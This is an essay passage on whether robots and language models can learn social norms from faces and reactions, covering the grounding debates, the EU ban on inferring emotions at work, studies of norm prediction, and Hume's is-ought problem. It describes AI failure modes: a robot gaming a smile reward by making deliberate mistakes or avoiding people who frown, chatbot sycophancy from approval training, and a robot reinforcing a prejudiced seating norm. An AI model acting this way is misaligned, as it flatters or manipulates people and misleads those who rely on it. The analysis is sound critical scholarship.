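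Learning values from behaviour may still be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions and enough data will suffice, and a few assumptions would be much easier to write down than every norm in an office. But Janhonen's proposal can't start from reactions alone, because the classifier that labels a frown as disapproval already relies on an assumption about what people want.

### Learning to produce smiles

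So far, the robot has treated reactions as evidence of what people value. A simpler design would reward it directly for each smile, so anything that produced smiles would count as success. The robot might learn to tell jokes, seek out cheerful people or make funny mistakes.

An experiment with a dancing robot suggests that the last of these could happen in practice. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. The experimenters had the robot get part of the dance wrong by adding movements or leaving some out. Two researchers then counted the teachers' reactions on video. The table gives the average number of reactions for each stretch of dancing with one arm or leg.

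| Reaction | Robot danced correctly | Robot made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |

On these figures, a robot rewarded for smiles would get about twice as many by making mistakes as by dancing correctly. Subtracting frowns from smiles would solve the problem in this case, since correct dancing would score −0.14 and mistakes −0.38. But the robot could then raise its score by avoiding people who frown a lot.

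Hayes and colleagues had only 11 participants, so they ran no significance tests, and the difference in smiles may be due to chance. They suggest that some people found the first mistake amusing and later ones annoying.

Chatbots provide evidence on a much larger scale, because developers train them on the answers that people prefer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models optimised for user satisfaction often agreed with users instead of correcting them.

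Some of that research is about norms, including a comparison of models with human commenters on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters often point out the person's fault, whereas GPT-4-class models tended to be supportive and gloss over it. A model that makes this mistake misjudges norms in favour of the person whose approval it receives. However, the comparison doesn't establish that training on approval caused this.

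*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for people's well-being, suggests that if raters reward affirmation, a model learns to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing. It also notes that OpenAI has had to roll back updates that made its models too flattering. The rollbacks show that the problem has occurred in a real product, but they are much weaker evidence about its cause than a controlled experiment would be.

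The closest experiment is in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Training models to sound warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points on the original questions, and by 10.98 points when the user had stated a belief. The extra 3.38 points measure sycophancy. The experiment supports only part of the concern. It shows that a pleasing manner can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that rewarding approval would produce such a manner, because the researchers trained the models for warmth instead.

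An office robot could go wrong in a similar way. It might learn to make people smile by apologising charmingly, but keep driving between them while they talk.

Developers can reduce the incentive by treating a smile as evidence about what people want, as in the cooperative game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, rather than as the reward. Suppose the robot tells a joke that makes 90% of people smile, whether or not they mind its driving. A smile is then no evidence about whether they mind, so if the robot gives a norm against its driving a probability of 0.3, the probability stays at 0.3 and the robot gains nothing by joking. This works only if the robot has an accurate model of its own influence. If it wrongly assumed that only 20% of people who mind would smile at the joke, a single smile would lower the norm's probability from 0.3 to 0.09.

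Another remedy is to judge a system by people's longer-term interests, as *Position* recommends, but these are harder to measure than smiles. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as a system pushing someone into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. A developer would first need to know that function to apply the definition.

### People who show little

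A robot would learn more from some people than from others, even if it never tried to influence anyone. Hayes and colleagues counted an average of about 32 reactions per participant, but 77.5 for the most expressive one. Three participants showed hardly any, even when they had noticed the robot's mistakes. Another participant frowned twice, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, but then told the robot it had done the dance correctly.

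These differences can lead a robot to treat people unfairly. Suppose five expressive people work along one corridor and five reserved people along another, and all ten mind the robot equally. Each time it passes, each expressive person frowns with probability 0.6 and each reserved person with probability 0.2. The robot would average three frowns per trip in the first corridor and one in the second. If it aimed to minimise frowns, it would always use the second corridor, and the reserved people would bear all the disturbance.

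The robot could correct for this if it knew how expressive each person was. Suppose expressive people frown with probability 0.15 when they don't mind, and reserved people with probability 0.05. A frown from either group is then four times as likely when the person minds as when they don't, so the robot should give frowns from both groups equal weight. But a calm face is much weaker evidence that a reserved person doesn't mind, as it is in an office where people hide their disapproval. With reserved people, the robot would do better to ask.

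Masking, or hiding one's feelings, can also skew what a robot learns from faces. It is probably most common among people with little power, such as a temporary worker who doesn't want to be seen scowling at the manager's new robot. The robot could therefore end up following the norms of people who feel free to show disapproval.

Automatic cue readers can add their own errors. A robot using the movement classifier from the Tohoku experiment would probably miss more objections from the restrained Japanese performers than from the Taiwanese ones. Llama-3.2-11b-Vision judged gestures less accurately outside American contexts.

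Suppose a robot detects 90% of one group's frowns but only 50% of another's. If both groups frown with probability 0.6, the robot will register 0.54 frowns per person in the first group and 0.30 in the second. More recordings won't correct this, because the detection rates stay the same.

To find such a bias, developers have to test the reader on each group separately, which may require sensitive data such as people's ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to use such data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now covers more kinds of AI system and more of the organisations that use them. Organisations may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

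### Consent to constant observation

A robot would have to observe colleagues' faces and voices for weeks to learn how expressive each person is. It would also record visitors, who may not realise that it is learning from them. Employees can refuse in theory, but may worry about how their employer would react. Refusals are also awkward to respect, because the robot has to recognise a person before it can ignore their face. A badge would avoid this, as would areas where the robot switches off its camera and microphone.

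Informed consent can also change people's reactions. Hayes and colleagues didn't tell participants until afterwards that they were studying responses to mistakes, because they thought knowing would change how people behaved. An employer can't reasonably deceive its staff for months, and people who know that their frowns steer the robot will start to frown on purpose. That might make the frowns clearer, but the robot would no longer be learning from spontaneous reactions.

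### The EU ban on inferring emotions

In the European Union, consent may not be enough to make inferring someone's emotions lawful. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 regulation amending the Act left it unchanged.

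The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. The table summarises some of their examples.

| What the system does | Banned? |
|---|---|
| Detects that someone is smiling, without inferring an emotion | No |
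| Infers from a frown that an employee is angry | Yes |
| Infers emotions from written text | No |
| Infers the emotions of call-centre staff from their voices | Yes |
| Infers the emotions of a call centre's customers from their voices | No |
| Detects that a pilot or driver is tired | No, because tiredness is a physical state |
| Monitors employees' general stress levels | Yes |

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the European Commission interprets to include facial expressions, voice, posture and movement. A system may therefore infer that an employee is annoyed from a transcript, but not from the employee's tone. This is a serious obstacle to the proposal that robots learn norms from nonverbal cues, because most of those cues count as biometric data.

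Under these guidelines, the robot in the corridor would probably be allowed to detect the frown and the step back, but not to infer that the person was angry. Calling the result "disapproval" might not help, because the Commission wants "emotions" read broadly, to include intentions, and warns against evading the ban by referring to attitudes. A developer could argue that the robot infers only a norm, not anyone's feelings. None of the Commission's examples quite matches this case, and the argument would be hard to defend if the robot first classifies each reaction as approval or disapproval.

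The word "workplace" is similarly broad, covering offices, warehouses, shops and temporary sites. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A robot in a shop could learn from the faces of customers but not staff. If a system is aimed at other people but sometimes picks up employees, the Commission considers it outside the ban, provided the organisation using it has safeguards to protect them. The Commission also excludes care robots and other systems in the medical field, so the hospital robot that learns bedside etiquette from its patients might be legal.

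The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, and an employer may use the system only as far as is strictly necessary. For example, the employer may measure stress in people who operate dangerous machines, but not use the data to assess their performance. A robot could perhaps stop because a worker looked frightened of its moving arm. But since the employer can't reuse data collected for safety, the robot couldn't also use the worker's reaction to learn how to be polite.

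Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for consent. For systems that qualify as medical or safety measures, the European Commission treats consent as a further requirement under data protection law, and employers must also consult workers or their representatives. Member states may adopt stricter rules, including a ban on the medical uses at work.

Outside work and education, systems that infer emotions from biometric data are legal in principle, but the AI Act classifies them as high-risk. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for this category by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes. The delay did not cover the transparency rules for emotion recognition, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT.

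An office robot in the EU could still learn norms from the routes people take, as long as it doesn't infer their emotions or intentions from how they move. It could also ask people to press a button or type a comment when it has annoyed them, but it would then depend on the explicit feedback that embodied learning was supposed to supplement.

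## Whether words for norms need perception and action to have meaning

A system that learned only from typed comments might use the word "rude" just as people do. But according to the meaning claim from the first section, it still wouldn't mean anything by the word, because it has never perceived or done anything the word is about.

### The dictionary and the octopus

The best-known argument for this view comes from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the symbols inside a computer could have meaning in themselves, rather than only for the people who interpret them. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more strings of characters, but never to the things they refer to, such as a horse. A person who already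 speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings by guessing which strings match words they know, but a computer can't do that if it starts with no words it understands.

Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to what a system senses, then building the rest out of them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Whether "rude" needs its own link to perception therefore depends largely on whether a learner has to pick it up from examples, like "horse", or can learn it from other words, like "zebra".

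The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It has never encountered the things they write about, such as coconuts. Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus has access only to the words, so they think it can't learn that relation.

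They also predicted that the octopus would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they use a version in which the castaways might never notice the swap. Many people still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing, but in this version no reply from the octopus could prove them wrong.

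### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern form of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem, because language models represent words as vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols. They argue that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations, which the table illustrates with the word "frown".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
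| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Frown" and actual frowns |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of sights, sounds or movements | "Frown" and a stored image of one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Frown" and "scowl" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Two people agree that they mean a look of disapproval, not concentration |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Frown" and a database entry |

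Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. The other kinds of grounding connect it to further representations, each of which also needs explaining. A stored image of a frown is also numbers inside the robot, so something has to make those numbers represent frowns. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Harnad's appeal to the senses doesn't solve his problem. Harnad could reply that a real frown caused the image. Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree that causes matter, but text might provide a causal link too.

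Their own account sets two conditions, taken from mainstream theories of representation. First, an internal state has to carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because this information was useful. The second condition makes mistakes possible. A brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge, but smoke can't misrepresent a fire because it wasn't selected to carry information about it.

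Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions. The people who wrote the training text had perceived the world and acted in it, so the text carries information about the world at second hand. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still talk about it. The models meet the condition on selection because developers train chatbots to give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text may be enough in narrow areas. For instance, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can learn to track the pieces.

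The uranium example is weaker than it seems, because someone who has never encountered uranium has handled other metals and can build on words they already connect with experience, as in Harnad's zebra example. A language model trained on text has only second-hand links, a difference that Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge is substantial.

They also don't claim that language models understand anything. On their account, a model's word "rude" could refer to rudeness even if the model didn't understand why anyone minds it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) therefore questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

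### Why images or a body might not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Developers train a model on the recordings of millions of people to predict the next few seconds. This model would link the word "frown" to sights, sounds and movements about as closely as possible. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue data that people had produced. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that adding other channels isn't sufficient for reference, and they use the uranium example to argue that it isn't necessary either.

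They accept that the recordings would contain much more information than text about how the world is structured, so the thought experiment is not an argument against the information claim.

A 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, makes a similar point about bodies. If an engineer attaches a language model to a robot to translate requests into motor commands, the model's words don't gain new reference just because another part of the machine moves. Newer vision-language-action models differ because developers train them on perception and action together. Some of their internal states persist because those states help the robot bring about the right result.

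By this standard, a robot that learned to steer round conversations because people frowned might well have internal states about something in the corridor, but those states might not be about rudeness. Training that rewarded the robot for avoiding frowns would have selected states that predict frowns, and behaviour that draws a frown is not always rude. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general version of this worry, that the contents of AI systems' representations may not match human concepts at all.

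### How much of the world text preserves

In *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick replied to arguments like Harnad's and Bender and Koller's. She thinks it is too early to conclude that language models lack grounding, and wants researchers to settle the question by studying models' internal representations. Her case depends on text containing structure that comes from people who do perceive the world.

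Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a language model trained on text, a few colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for those colours. GPT-3 could then produce good codes for other colour names. It also learned to use words like "left" and "right" in small grids made of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids. It had evidently learned a good deal about how colours relate to each other and how directions do.

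A matching structure doesn't establish reference, because almost any two sets of things can easily be mapped onto each other in some way. Patel and Pavlick's examples also gave GPT-3 part of the link between words and codes. But their results count against the idea that text contains nothing about the world except which words go together.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, explain what each side should predict, without taking sides. If learning statistical patterns from more kinds of data is enough, models should get better at subjects like colour and smell once developers add suitable data. If not, those subjects should remain difficult.

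The results so far are mixed. Vision models often fail to learn colour when they learn to classify images, and those that do learn it judge the similarity of colours differently from people, so visual input wasn't enough. But adding information about the chemical composition of molecules improved language models' predictions about smell. The models still couldn't smell, so they had lacked information rather than sensation.

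In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects this way of settling the dispute. He finds selection-based theories convincing for animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, but not for language models, which developers select for producing adequate language. He thinks a language model derives its connection to the world from its human raters, so no test conducted in words could distinguish real grounding from a very good command of language.

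Borrowing meaning from human raters seems less of a problem for norm words than for "dog". People's expectations of one another are part of what makes an act rude among them, whereas a rater's opinion doesn't make an animal a dog. A rater who marks "it's rude to push in" as correct therefore supplies a small part of what "rude" describes. However, the rater may belong to a different group from the people in the corridor and may not share their expectations.

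### "Too close", "rude" and "promise"

The case that norm words need perception to have meaning is strongest for "too close", which refers partly to a feeling of intrusion. A language model can learn from text how much distance people usually want from strangers, and that they accept much less in a lift. But it can't determine whether a particular person is being crowded unless somebody describes the scene.

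A depth camera can measure how close someone is standing without feeling crowded. If "too close" means "closer than this group accepts", a robot that has a camera and knows the norm well seems to have all it needs. If the phrase means "close enough to feel like an intrusion", the robot could still predict that feeling in others, just as a person with no fear of heights can predict who will be afraid on a balcony. Someone who holds that words for norms need perception and action to have meaning would have to argue that the robot must be able to feel crowded itself. That is a much stronger requirement than perception, and a camera wouldn't satisfy it.

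The word "rude" depends little on any one of the senses, such as sight or hearing. People can be rude by what they write in a letter, by pushing in or by saying nothing. These acts don't look or sound alike, but people tend to respond to them in similar ways. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. The theory covers norms whether or not people can put them into words.

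If something like this is right, a learner needs evidence about what people sanction, and text contains plenty of it. Complaints, apologies and novels describe thousands of rude acts and people's reactions to them. Perception matters mainly for norms that people enforce with a look and never discuss. It gives the learner better evidence about what is rude, but it doesn't seem to be part of what "rude" means. In Harnad's terms, "rude" is closer to "zebra", which can be learned from a description, than to "horse", which is learned from seeing examples, as long as the learner already partly understands words like "annoy" and "expect".

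The claim that words for norms need perception to have meaning is weakest for "promise". If someone promises a colleague a report by Friday, they take on an obligation, the colleague can rely on it, and only the colleague can release them from it. None of this has a characteristic look or sound, and two people who have never met can do it by email. Much of the word's meaning lies in its relations to words such as "owe", "rely" and "break", which text records well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such relations may be the whole meaning of "and" or "or". That can't be quite true of "promise", because a promise is also about something outside language, in this case delivering a report by Friday.

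A language model may lack the ability to take part in promising. If a chatbot writes "I promise to remind you tomorrow" but keeps no memory of the conversation and can't send messages, it has used the word correctly but can't do what it said it would. This is a reason to doubt that it made a promise, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it represents what a promise is, since a person who is bad at keeping promises may still understand what they are. The word "promise" therefore supports the participation claim more than the meaning claim, and a camera or a robot arm would do little to help a model take part.

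### What blind and deaf people know

Studying people born blind can test whether a missing sense leaves a gap in a word's meaning. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who took "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. When they told her she could touch an object but not look at it, she only tapped it. She also understood that sighted people can see things from a distance.

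Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's More to "Sparkle" than Meets the Eye*, asked adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Adults born blind distinguished words like "peek" and "stare" much as sighted adults did. So someone who has never seen anyone stare can presumably know what staring is and why people find it rude.

Language doesn't pass on everything, however. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny found that blind and sighted people agreed much better about animals' shape than about their colour. This is surprising, because sighted people find colours easy to name. The researchers suggest that blind people work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, which is a better guide to shape than to colour. People may also seldom mention an animal's colour because everyone around them can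 see it, and norms that seem obvious could go unmentioned in the same way.

Evidence from deaf children shows how much can go wrong without language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born. These children see faces, gestures and reactions all day, but some get little usable language for years.

For *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Brenda Schick and colleagues gave 176 deaf children tasks such as predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age, but deaf children of hearing parents were significantly behind, even on tasks that required little language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found a related pattern in Nicaragua, where deaf people have developed a new sign language since the 1970s. Older signers had learned an early form of it with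 few signs for mental states, and did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. The older signers' understanding improved after they learned more of these signs.

These tasks don't test norms, but judging someone's behaviour often requires knowing what they believed. A person who walks into a meeting is rude if they knew about it, but only mistaken if they thought the room was empty. The results suggest that plenty of exposure to nonverbal cues isn't enough to learn such distinctions on time.

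The evidence from deaf children and blind people doesn't show that language alone would be enough. Deaf children without early language also miss conversation, so they lose some social participation. Blind people still have bodies, other senses and people who respond to them. Nobody has raised a child on text alone, so the closest available test uses language models.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

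In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 everyday acts with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

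The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average American rating of each scenario and measured how far each model and each participant was from the actual averages. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the comparison is fairer when the models' estimates are rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Average error | Average error, rounded | People it beat | People it beat, rounded |
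|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The abstract leaves GPT-4.5's result unrounded but rounds the other three, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look slightly larger than it is.

The people and the models also did different tasks, since the models predicted the average rating while the people gave their own. If one person rates an act 3 and another rates it 7, the average is 5. Each person is 2 points off, even if they know the other's rating, while a model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people's ratings are largely estimates of a shared standard rather than personal preferences. That may be partly true, but they agree that future studies should give people and models the same task. The results show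 that the models predict the average well, but not that they know norms better than nearly everyone.

The models also made some of the same errors, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. All four rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did (6.11 to 7.53, against a human average of 4.57) and mumbling there as less acceptable (1.04 to 1.92, against 4.00). Three of the four rated reading in church far below the human rating of 6.43.

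To explain the errors the models shared, Strimling and colleagues suggest that people rating reading in church were thinking of hymns and prayers, that films and books may exaggerate how often couples kiss in cinemas, and that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film. They think the errors may show that some social understanding requires more than patterns in text, though they call this speculative. The errors are weak evidence for that. GPT-5 overrated reading in church instead of underrating it, and any model could learn about hymn books from text. Models trained on much of the same text would also tend to share its biases.

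The paper claims that its results challenge strong theories that cultural competence requires embodied experience, though it allows that complete social cognition may need a combination of statistical, experiential and embodied knowledge. The first claim depends on the models having learned from language alone, which the study assumes but doesn't test. All four models can process images, so they were not trained purely on text. But none of them had acted among people as a robot would, so the results count against the idea that a system needs a body to predict what Americans find appropriate.

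The study is relevant mainly to "rude" among the three norm words, because none of the 37 acts concerns how close to stand or whether to keep a promise.

### What an average leaves untested

Norms belong to groups, and a model can predict one country's averages without predicting how norms differ between groups. Three of the same researchers tested this a year later in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with survey ratings of 150 scenarios by people in 90 societies.

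All four models made societies look too similar. Average ratings of the same scenario varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of an act. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averages, calculated across societies for each scenario, averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. Prompts in local languages helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when prompted in Arabic.

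The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about acts they consider vulgar. If so, models learn more from text about norms that people argue about than about norms that people take for granted, as the information claim would predict. But the study covered only 15 behaviours and didn't test whether images or interaction would fill the gap. The samples were also not nationally representative. On average, 70% of participants were students, although a separate analysis of students' ratings suggested that this wasn't the main cause of the models' errors.

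An average also hides disagreement within a group. If kissing at the cinema has an average rating of 4.57, nearly everyone may be mildly uneasy about it, or half may approve while the other half strongly object. A robot needs to know which is the case to avoid annoying people.

Both studies also describe the situation in words, so neither tests whether a model can detect that it is in a church or that someone has started to cry. A model that gives laughing at a funeral a low rating has recognised a norm, but the rating doesn't show whether the model would follow it.

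## What makes a learned norm the right one

Suppose a railway company puts a robot on its trains to help passengers find seats. Nobody writes rules for the robot, so it learns from passengers' behaviour and glances. After a few months it learns, correctly, that most passengers avoid sitting next to members of a minority group, and that the few who do sit there often get disapproving looks. It starts guiding people away from those seats, and soon members of the minority sit alone while other passengers have to stand.

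The robot hasn't misread anyone. Better cameras or a better model of how people react would only make it more confident.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume described this problem in *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He noticed that writers on morality moved from statements about what is the case to statements about what people ought to do without explaining the step. Philosophers still dispute whether Hume thought the step was impossible or only that nobody had justified it. Either way, "most passengers avoid this seat" doesn't entail "passengers ought to avoid this seat". The robot would need another premise, such as "people ought to do what most people do", and it can't get that premise by watching passengers.

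Developers who reward the robot for matching passengers' choices are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that those choices are right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. Learning from examples only moves the moral decision earlier, to when developers decide whose behaviour to include in the data and whether to exclude clearly unethical people.

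Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that behaviour alone can reveal what people want. Even if the robot knew every passenger's wishes perfectly, Hume's problem would remain, because facts about what people want don't by themselves establish what the robot ought to do.

In 1964 the philosopher John Searle argued that some facts entail obligations. If Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", he has made a promise, so he has taken on an obligation, so he ought to pay. A common reply is that the rules of promising require Jones to pay, but we can still ask whether to respect those rules. Similarly, the robot can learn by observation that these passengers' standards forbid taking the seat, but not whether those standards deserve respect.

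### What people do, expect and approve of

Even the claim about passengers' standards goes beyond what their conduct shows. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates several things that counting seat choices would not distinguish. The table applies her distinctions to the train.

| | On the train | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Most passengers avoid the seat | Where people sit |
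| Empirical expectation: what people believe others do | Passengers expect others to avoid it | Surprise when someone sits there |
| Normative expectation: what people believe others think they ought to do | Passengers believe others would disapprove if they sat there | Checking other people's faces before choosing a seat |
| Personal normative belief: what people themselves think others ought to do | Some passengers approve of the avoidance and some don't | Answers given in private |

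A disapproving glance is hard to place in this table. The person may really disapprove, or may be pretending to because they think the other passengers expect it.

According to Bicchieri, a social norm exists when people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both kinds of expectation. For a convention, such as greeting people with a bow or a handshake, expecting others to follow it is enough. The robot could look for this condition by comparing a full carriage with one where nobody is watching. If passengers take the seat when unobserved, they were probably responding to what others might think. If they still avoid it, habit or their own prejudice is a better explanation, and there may be no social norm.

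People can also follow a norm that few of them support because they think the others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose that 20 of 100 passengers want people to avoid the seat. Another 70 have no objection to sitting there, but they see others avoiding it, wrongly conclude that most of them object, and avoid it too. The robot then records that 90% of passengers avoid the seat, although only 20% want people to avoid it. If the robot guided passengers elsewhere, it would give the 70 more evidence that everyone agrees.

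A norm can last even when everyone would be better off without it, because nobody wants to be the first to break it. In Bicchieri's example of honour killing, the best outcome for a family is that the whole community abandons the practice. The second best is to follow it along with everyone else, the third is to follow it after everyone else has stopped, and the worst is to abandon it alone. So each family does better by following the norm as long as the others do. Telling people what others really think may not be enough to end the norm, because they also need to trust that nobody will punish them for stopping.

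The robot could discover pluralistic ignorance by asking passengers in private. But if they all said they approved of avoiding the seat, the robot would have learned only that the norm had real support. To explain why the norm would still be wrong, we need an account of what makes a norm right, and philosophers have offered several.

### Treating acts as mistakes

One answer is that a community's practice makes acts correct or incorrect. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to count in twos. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. The examples he has seen fit his rule as well as they fit the teacher's, and he could misunderstand any further explanation. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule is a practice, in which people train each other and correct each other's mistakes. His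 readers disagree about whether following a rule always requires a community.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom argued that norms can't just be regularities in what people do, because any series of acts fits some regularity, so nobody could ever make a mistake. They can't all be stated rules either, since people would need further rules for applying those. For Brandom, norms begin with people treating acts as correct or incorrect, for example by rewarding or punishing them.

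This account suits a machine that learns from gesture and tone. When someone frowns at the machine or answers it sharply, they may be treating what it did as a mistake, which is the evidence it needs. It could not get that evidence just by counting where people sit. However, the passengers who glance disapprovingly on the train also treat sitting in the wrong place as a mistake, so the account seems to support the prejudiced norm.

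Brandom can reply that the community as a whole does not have final authority. Participants assess each other's assessments, so a majority can be wrong. Members of the minority are participants too, so when one of them glares back at a passenger, the glare is also a correction. A robot that recorded only the first glance would misrepresent the practice. It would also need to recognise when people sanction others for sanctioning.

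If members of the minority had learned to keep quiet, the robot would find nothing in the practice to object to. Brandom's account allows that a lone dissenter might be right, but doesn't explain what would make them right. That may be too much to expect, since Wittgenstein and Brandom mainly wanted to explain what makes it correct to apply a word or rule in a certain way, and people can apply an unjust rule correctly.

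### Feelings of approval and blame

Hume traced morality to feeling. He suggested that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is its wickedness. You find the wickedness only when you notice your own disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind rather than qualities of objects.

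Hume argued that moral judgements can't come from reason alone, because they move people to act and reason alone never does. He also pointed out that a sapling which outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Critics reply that the sapling has no will. Hume answered that the will only explains how the killing came about and doesn't change the relation between parent and offspring, though many people would say that the will is exactly what matters.

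In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Jesse Prinz defended a modern version of sentimentalism. On his view, to judge an act wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions such as anger or disgust when others do it, and guilt or shame when one does it oneself. Janhonen's proposal relies on a similar theory of moral judgement.

If feelings make things right or wrong, faces and voices are the best evidence of right and wrong a robot could have. But prejudice is also a feeling. Passengers may avoid a seat because the person next to it disgusts them, and their disgust may be as strong and sincere as anyone's anger at a theft.

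Hume replied that feelings count as moral only when they arise from considering someone's character in general, apart from our own interests. We correct for our own position much as we correct for distance when judging size. A passenger who imagined the journey from the position of the person everyone avoids would probably feel differently about the avoidance. Prinz was more willing to accept that right and wrong vary with people's sentiments, so he would have to say that the avoidance can be right by the passengers' morality and wrong by someone else's. But he could still criticise the passengers' morality for resting on false beliefs about the minority.

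Hume's reply means that the robot would need to estimate how people would feel if they were informed and impartial, rather than add up their reactions as they come. A passing glance contains very little information about that. A robot without feelings might still make good estimates, but by Hume's argument, knowing which acts people would condemn wouldn't by itself give it a motive to avoid them.

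### Having something at stake

Enactivism is a theory in cognitive science that thinking arises from a living thing's interaction with its surroundings. Its supporters would say that the robot can't have norms of its own, because nothing matters to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium only because the bacterium has to keep producing itself. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that an organism must monitor whether its situation is getting better or worse, since otherwise it could only be alive or dead and nothing could be slightly bad for it.

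On this view, a designed machine falls short even if it behaves well. *Geospatial semantics* (2009), which summarises Di Paolo's ideas, explains that a system whose identity comes from a designer can only obey the rules built into it. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies a related test to language models. To count as an agent, a system must produce and maintain itself as an individual, act according to its own goals or norms, and be the source of its actions rather than just being driven by its surroundings.

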